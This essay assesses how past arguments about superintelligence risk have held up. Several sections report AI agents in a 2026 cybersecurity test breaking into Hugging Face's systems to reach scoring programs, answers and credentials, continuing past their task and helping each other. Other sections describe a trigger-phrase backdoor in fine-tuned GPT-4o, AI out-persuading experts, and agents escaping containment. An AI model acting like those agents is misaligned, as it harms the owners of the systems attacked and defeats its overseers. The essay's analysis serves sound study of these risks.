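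Brooks wrote in 2017 that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to spread widely than people imagine. This partly holds, since driverless cars and household robots have spread slowly, but ChatGPT spread faster than almost anyone expected. The strongest version of the claim is that companies take years to change how they work even when the software is available immediately, and this has held so far. It is too early to test the specific timescales: 20 years for software, 50 for the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades".

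### A laboratory doesn't have to wait

Brooks used slow deployment as an argument against fear of superintelligence. He considered an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paper clips a fantasy, because people will be worrying about the physical wiring of factories for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

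One reply is that an AI company's engineers can use its new models without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt them. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while fewer than a quarter of American firms report using AI. If using AI for AI research leads to superintelligence, the slowest adopters in the economy don't determine how long it takes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their argument depends on a question raised in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which is whether a company can develop general intelligence in a laboratory or the system has to learn from use in the real world. In programming and mathematics, a machine can check much of its own work, so it needs few customers. But many of the lessons of running a hospital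 come from patients, staff and mistakes that no laboratory contains. Slow adoption could therefore delay a machine that exceeds people at nearly everything without much delaying one that exceeds them at AI research.

Adoption also brings in money for chips, but slow adoption has not held the AI companies back much so far. Epoch AI found that the major companies' combined annualised revenues grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's early success, and investors have provided far more money than those revenues because they expect later sales. If those sales failed to appear, slow adoption would become a real obstacle to superintelligence.

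Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even gradual effects wouldn't make AI normal, because a technology can change the world slowly and still differ in kind from all earlier ones. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the planet, but they still helped drive the mammoths to extinction.

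Slow adoption also undermines another of Brooks's reasons for calm. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, after merely annoying machines and then really grumpy ones, so people would have plenty of experience by the time a dangerous one appeared. People get that experience only if the machines spread as they improve. If companies take ten years to adopt each generation of AI while developers privately use a new one every few months, most people will know only systems that are years behind the ones developers are using.

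## Cegłowski's claims that an AI would lack reach and motive and that the risk cannot be tested

In his 2016 talk, published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski expected an AI's own limits to protect people, rather than the slow-moving economy Rodney Brooks relied on. He argued that the AI would sit on a server with no way to act except by talking, and that a mind complex enough to be dangerous would probably rather do other things than destroy the world. He also complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology".

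### The cat and the carrier

Cegłowski thought an AI would start out "lacking agency in the world", and compared it to Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could barely move, so however much feline psychology he studied, he couldn't make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski argued that a body might not help much either. Einstein could grab the cat, but that would have nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat would fight back. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

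Matthew Graves replied for MIRI in January 2017 that an AI with an internet connection wouldn't need a body. It could trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers, copy itself onto them and hire people. It could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to put a cat in a carrier. On the emus, Graves thought that intelligence wins when encounters are repeated. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and later with traps, poison and birth control.

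Graves also pointed out that people are easier to persuade than cats, because they cooperate and act on abstract ideas, while nobody can offer a cat money or convince it that vets are good for its health. Cegłowski's own talk counts against the comparison, since he called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and said that clever believers in superintelligence "can argue you into the ground". If clever people can do that to him, it is odd to assume that a cleverer machine couldn't.

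### Fourteen minutes of text

In 2016 no machine could converse well enough for anyone to test this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

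The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best of the trained or selected ones won prizes of up to £1,000. This is how much each group raised agreement above the comparison group:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the proposals a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
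| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the proposals, then did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

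The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An AI that persuades by making many claims may not need to "think like a human", which Cegłowski doubted an AI could learn to do.

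In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for money, and £1 was at stake, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could persuade a reluctant engineer to do something that might get him fired.

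An AI might not need that particular engineer, though. Hawking had one cat, but an AI can talk to thousands of people at once. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to a dangerous request, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of 300 people agrees is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

On average, 297 of them would refuse, and any of those might raise the alarm. This is a better reason than the cat example to think an AI might struggle.

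Developers also now routinely give AI agents tools and internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic reported similar incidents.

The claim that an AI would lack agency in the world is therefore out of date. The milder claim that an AI "might struggle to get us to do what it wants" partly holds. Most people who opposed a proposal did not come to support it, and the changes of opinion mostly faded, but the AI still did better than the experts.

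### The secure webcam

Cegłowski argued that nobody could write a flawless moral code into an AI and keep it intact through thousands of rounds of self-modification. "We can't build anything right," he told his audience. "We can't even build a secure webcam." Eight days earlier, attackers had used hijacked webcams and other household devices to cut many Americans off from Twitter and Netflix. His other example was Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, where someone had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars.

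The arithmetic supports him. If each round has a 99.9% chance of leaving the AI's values intact, the chance that they survive 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. After 5,000 rounds it is less than 1%.

But this is a reason to worry. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its designers got its goals right, and Cegłowski replied that they wouldn't. If both are correct, the only safe course is not to build one. The remark is reassuring only to someone who already believes, for other reasons, that a superintelligence won't arrive. The remark also undermines the argument about the cat, because an AI on a server has far more reach if all the software around it is insecure.

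Graves agreed that engineers shouldn't count on perfection. He wanted them to design AI systems that pursue limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and let people correct them, so that a mistake needn't be fatal. Most Ethereum users were able to undo the theft a month later by adopting a new version of the shared records, but Cegłowski and Bostrom were arguing about a case in which there might be no second chance.

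The webcam remark holds up well ten years later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Cegłowski was right about the engineering, but his opponents can cite the same failures as evidence for their own position.

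### Poems about paper clips

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paper clips and uses people as raw material. Cegłowski didn't believe in such a machine because he thought complex minds were likely to have complex motives. He thought a real paper-clip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing about them on Reddit. He also suggested that an AI might be lazy, and use its "powers of hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies. His example was the smartest person he had ever met, a roommate who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*.

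Graves answered that a complex mind can serve a simple goal. A company that tries to maximise its value to shareholders needs elaborate plans and thousands of employees, but its goal can be stated in one sentence. Suppose a machine chooses between plans by estimating how many paper clips each will produce. If a poem produces none and a factory has a 60% chance of producing a million, the machine compares 0 with 600,000 and builds the factory. Even an excellent argument that poetry is worth more would not change either estimate.

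He also thought that Cegłowski had slightly misstated Bostrom, who claimed that self-improvement and staying switched on would be useful for many different goals, not that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself. Graves saw some hope in the roommate, who showed that an intelligent mind needn't maximise anything, but he noted that companies have little reason to pay for a machine that plays *World of Warcraft* all day.

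OpenAI published a small example of single-mindedness two months after Cegłowski's talk. It had trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, which awarded them for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players. The program was very simple, though, so its behavior couldn't settle what a complex mind would do.

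### What the agents were after

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence because the agents were much more capable. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had been given tasks that turned out to have no solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had an AI classify the reasons that 100 of the agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining the attack. Each agent could give more than one.

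| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents kept pursuing a passing score long after a sensible person would have reported that the task was impossible. They resembled the paper-clip maximiser in this much more than the roommate. Many knew that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

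The agents' motives were somewhat mixed, however. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One refused to join the attack because it seemed malicious. Another asked the group about emailing a researcher to request access to private data, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only weak and rare signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, but they also found no case of an agent trying to alert anyone.

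In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers, and was surprised by how much they helped one another. She thought they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan. Even so, she felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so.

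The evidence doesn't establish which of these readings is right. The investigators didn't have time to check the AI's classifications carefully, and they warn that the motives were often ambiguous. An agent's written reasoning also may not be what causes its behaviour. An agent that values high scores and an agent with a trained habit of never giving up might write the same sentences and do the same things. The 66 agents' interest in infrastructure or credentials doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake, since access could help them with the test.

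The sample is also narrow. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) says that most of the activity came from a single internal model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Other models might have given up or reported the problem. The Decoder says METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them.

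Cegłowski's claim that complex minds will have complex motives partly holds. The agents expressed several motives, including concern for other agents and occasional scruples, but most still pursued one narrow aim with great persistence. The strongest reading of the claim, that a superintelligence is unlikely to be single-minded, can't be tested yet. The incident also counts against Graves's hope that limited tasks would make AI safer, because the agents' tasks were narrow but nothing effectively limited what they would do to complete them.

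### Experiments on alignment

Graves conceded more on testing than on anything else, calling the difficulty of checking predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". Failure does little harm when a child tests a sandcastle, but a badly designed plane may kill its test pilot, and Graves considered threats to human survival the most extreme case. MIRI responded by stating its ideas precisely enough for other people to find mistakes in them. Graves hoped that in ten years work on AI safety would "just feel like normal research".

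A danger can also be real even if nobody can safely test for it. Cegłowski began his talk with physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't safely find out by experiment, so they calculated that it wouldn't. He explained that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, so nobody can calculate whether a superintelligence would be safe or dangerous.

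Researchers can now do experiments on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which began with an accidental discovery. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code that has a security flaw but doesn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI.

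They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave what the researchers called misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included saying that AI should enslave humans and giving users harmful advice. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

To find out what had caused the change, the researchers trained a second copy on secure code. It behaved normally, so further training on code wasn't enough to cause the change. They trained a third copy on the same insecure code as the first, but changed the users' requests to ask for flawed code for a security class. That copy also behaved normally, so the flawed code wasn't enough either. The change seems to have depended on the assistant giving flawed code to people who hadn't asked for it.

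In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have concluded that it was safe.

In June 2025 a team at OpenAI extended this work. They found patterns inside such models that tracked the bad behaviour, and showed that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the behaviour. Experimental science normally works this way, with researchers building on each other's results, and it is close to what Graves hoped for.

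These experiments are limited because Betley and colleagues chose questions likely to reveal the problem, and because saying that AI should enslave humans is very different from trying to do it. A model that behaves well in tests might also behave differently once it has real power, as the trigger phrase illustrates on a small scale. Researchers can test parts of the argument for AI risk, including persuasion, deception and how training shapes behaviour, but they would have to build a superintelligence to test whether people would keep control of it.

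Cegłowski's claim that the risk cannot be tested is out of date, though it fairly described most work on superintelligence in 2016. The claim still holds on its strongest reading, that nobody can test the final catastrophe itself. Nobody can test a nuclear war either, but people don't usually consider that a reason to stop worrying about one.

Cegłowski's admirers have tended to make the claim stronger than he did. Boing Boing's *AI alarmism* (2016) called the idea of apocalyptic superintelligence "fundamentally evidence-free". The site recommended the talk again in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, but quoted his line about experiment without the words "given our current technology". Those words limited his claim to the technology of 2016, when it was nearly true. As of July 2026, Cegłowski had not added a correction or later comment to the copy of the talk on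 his own site.

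## How the proponents' own forecasts fared

The fullest record of the proponents' forecasts is an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, which began on a blog in 2008. MIRI collected it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI suddenly overtaking everyone else.

### A program that rewrites itself

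Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to grow out of a "seed AI", a term that he says, in his reply to Chollet for MIRI, he coined in 1998. A seed AI would be slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which would be enough to start a loop of self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a claim-by-claim comparison from 2023, quotes him as expecting a takeoff to last "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought it would take about ten important new ideas, or perhaps only one or two, and very little hardware. He guessed roughly that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. On those assumptions a small team could reach superintelligence first, and in 2006 his own organisation was raising money to try.

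In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished takeoffs that last days, months or decades, and thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. He argued that the first project could gain a decisive lead if the takeoff lasted only days, because two projects would be unlikely to go through it at the same time, whereas several could go through a decades-long takeoff together. He also thought AI probably wouldn't stop at the human level, which he compared to a train station called "Humanville".

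The first AI systems with broad abilities were language models, which large companies built at great cost. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Several competitors built similar systems within months of one another, and hundreds of millions of people were using them while they still made elementary mistakes.

Yudkowsky's claim that ideas matter far more than hardware is out of date. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in AI training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. New ideas such as the transformer mattered too, but they produced their results on machines far bigger than any desktop. Yudkowsky later said that the field needed so much computing power because of its researchers' limitations, not because computer science required it. He could be right, but his reply doesn't justify the forecast, because nobody can prove that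 a brilliant program for a 2008 desktop doesn't exist.

The claim that AI would pass rapidly through the human range partly holds. AI has often done so on single tasks, as on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Across the whole range of human abilities, though, the passage has taken at least four years and is still incomplete. The foom claim cannot yet be tested, because Yudkowsky gave no date and no AI has taken over the whole job of building its successor.

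### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson

Hanson thought that AI would grow the way economies do, through many small improvements that firms copy from each other. His *How Different AGI Software* compared a Go program to a single product and a general AI to a whole nation. One clever team can transform a product, but a nation grows more steadily because its growth combines the work of many teams. Hanson argued that no firm will get very far ahead if general AI resembles other broad software. He invited anyone who disagreed to gather data on software projects and show that AI was different.

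In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new Go program favoured his side. It had needed no human knowledge of the game. It was also simpler than its predecessor, and he counted this against the idea that AI needs many specialised parts from many companies. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing any human, without self-improvement. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game with exact rules, and replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

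He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this failed prediction as a sign that reality was more extreme than his own views.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much human knowledge. Later systems mostly support him. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says that OpenAI's program for Dota 2 did too, but that program learned by playing against itself. Language models are the more important case, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Reasoning models give Yudkowsky some support because they improve largely by practice, much as AlphaGo Zero did, but they practise only after they have learned from human writing.

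His 2017 argument partly holds. A program can do without human knowledge when it can play against itself and check who won, but nobody has built a general system without that knowledge.

The comparison goes through their other disagreements too. Its test is which man's followers would have been more surprised by later events.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
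| Will AI come before software copies of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can one AI project easily use another's improvements? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Is great computing power essential? | No | Largely | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Hanson for language models, Yudkowsky for Go |

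*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead, which seems right for these questions. The third row matters most for the fear of a single runaway project. Almost every company now uses some version of the transformer, so an improvement found in one laboratory soon works in the others. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design would form such different concepts that their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed information to one another in ordinary written language, though most were copies of one model.

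In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed another victory. He told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued AI could be, while Hanson's view implied that nothing like it should exist. It is hard to credit Yudkowsky with forecasting that simplicity and generality. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports searching the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely and finding none. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but a very complicated machine could do that too.

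More importantly, he conceded the same year that AI had improved a great deal just by getting bigger, without rewriting itself. This made it more plausible to him that AI would spend a while at an interesting level short of superintelligence before any foom. Bostrom has changed his emphasis too. In interviews around his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he said he was surprised by how human-like the new systems were. Neither man has given up the main argument, and *The Problem*, a more recent statement of it, still predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence.

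### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the most influential objection to foom by someone who shares the worry about AI. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it, and before that, one slightly worse again. Companies would use each of these systems, he argued, so the world should change a great deal before the most powerful one arrives.

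Christiano forecast a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy grows at about 3%, which doubles it in 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Neither doubling has happened, so his forecast can't yet be tested as worded. His reasoning has held up so far, because AI that helps with AI research came in a long series of versions, and the early ones were bad at it.

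Yudkowsky answers that smooth progress can still end in a jump. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and evolved by the same gradual process, but only humans went to the Moon. Events since GPT-3 can't refute this, because a jump could still be ahead.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one event on which their numerical forecasts differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, with a Brier penalty of about 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85. But both men thought the event unlikely, and one result is weak evidence about takeoff when the forecasts were this close.

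### Barnett on whether AI understands what people want

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie may grant the wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

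In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 doesn't behave like the broom. If you ask it to fill a cauldron, it understands that you don't want a flood. Barnett distinguished two problems that MIRI had worried about: writing down a function that scores outcomes roughly as a person would, and making an AI act on it. He thought GPT-4 came close to solving the first, because anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement. He concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it once did.

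Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett replied that he hadn't accused anyone of thinking otherwise. He was arguing that people can already access and use a model's knowledge of human values, long before superintelligence.

The exchange continued in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. One sceptic compared GPT-4's moral advice to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which also takes very little code and doesn't solve alignment. Someone replied that a language model inside an AI, unlike a stranger on the phone, would share all of the AI's information and keep up with its thinking. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had very clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts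 only after superintelligence, or just before it, and that the world had turned out "much more gradual".

The record supports that commenter. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's level of language ability so early, before it could match people at science in general.

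The expectation that usable knowledge of human values would come too late to help is therefore out of date, but Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing human values and caring about them still holds. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The attack also weakens Barnett's later summary of his view, that language models usually do what their users mean. They usually do, but the exceptions have become more serious as models have become more capable.

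### Forecasts with dates

The oldest of the famous dated forecasts is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on it, with $20,000 at stake. Under the bet's strict rules, each judge questions every candidate for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a character, but those conversations lasted five minutes. Kurzweil's claim isn't testable until the end of 2029. It looks much better than it did when he defended it to Kelly in 2017, but his general record is poor. Volunteers who checked his 1999 predictions about 2019 judged more than half of them false.

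Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three others published the far more detailed *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A median forecast should turn out too early about half the time, so a delay of a year or two wouldn't show that Kokotajlo had forecast badly.

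In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, marked their own work.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
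| Leader's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised that estimate upward. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, they averaged within each category first. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and the median across predictions is 84%.

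The SWE-bench prediction was the furthest off. The best score was 72% when they made the prediction, and they expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. Flaws in the test may partly explain this. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later found that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as the team's forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published on their website predicted. That curve contained an error, so it may be unfair to judge the team by it, but scoring claims as published requires using the 0.66 figure.

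At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. Takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect spending on chips and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some of their figures for the end of 2026 look more accurate. They forecast that AI would speed up research at the leading company 1.9-fold by then. METR also estimates a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic, though it didn't attribute all of it to AI. In a reply on Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders said that revenue had risen further above the scenario's forecast since February. They also expected models to complete three-week programming tasks 80% of the time, but the latest reports are of tasks that take about one week. The scenario's central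 claim, superintelligence by the end of 2027, can't be tested yet.

Kokotajlo had earned some attention with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post that came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* looks back at that post, which got most of the story right. Kokotajlo expected an AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and American limits on chip exports in 2024, and both came in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never amounted to much. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the dates.

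Other people who took superintelligence seriously made forecasts that were too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model that put transformative AI at around 2050. Alexander's review of the model, quoted by a reader under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on spending and chip prices but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual improvement compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% to a 243-fold gain.

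Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, by contrast expected progress too soon. He forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

Current forecasts are still about 20 years apart. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. In July, the forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, using a stricter definition of general AI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

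### What neither side expected

Etzioni treated a rich conversation with a machine as a warning that human-level AI was near, and Yudkowsky liked the idea that understanding English was almost as hard as running the world. Both expected language to be one of the last things a machine would master. Machines mastered it early, when they still couldn't count reliably or plan a week's work.

Both sides also pictured an AI in confinement. Cegłowski thought it would be stuck on its server. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played a captive AI and talked people into letting him out, using only text chat. In practice, companies connected their models to the internet because customers wanted them to, without the models having to persuade anyone.

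Professional AI forecasters made a related mistake as recently as 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that they overestimated the benchmark scores models would reach by the end of the year, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 overestimated them most. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the same group underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, forecasting only about half the actual figure.
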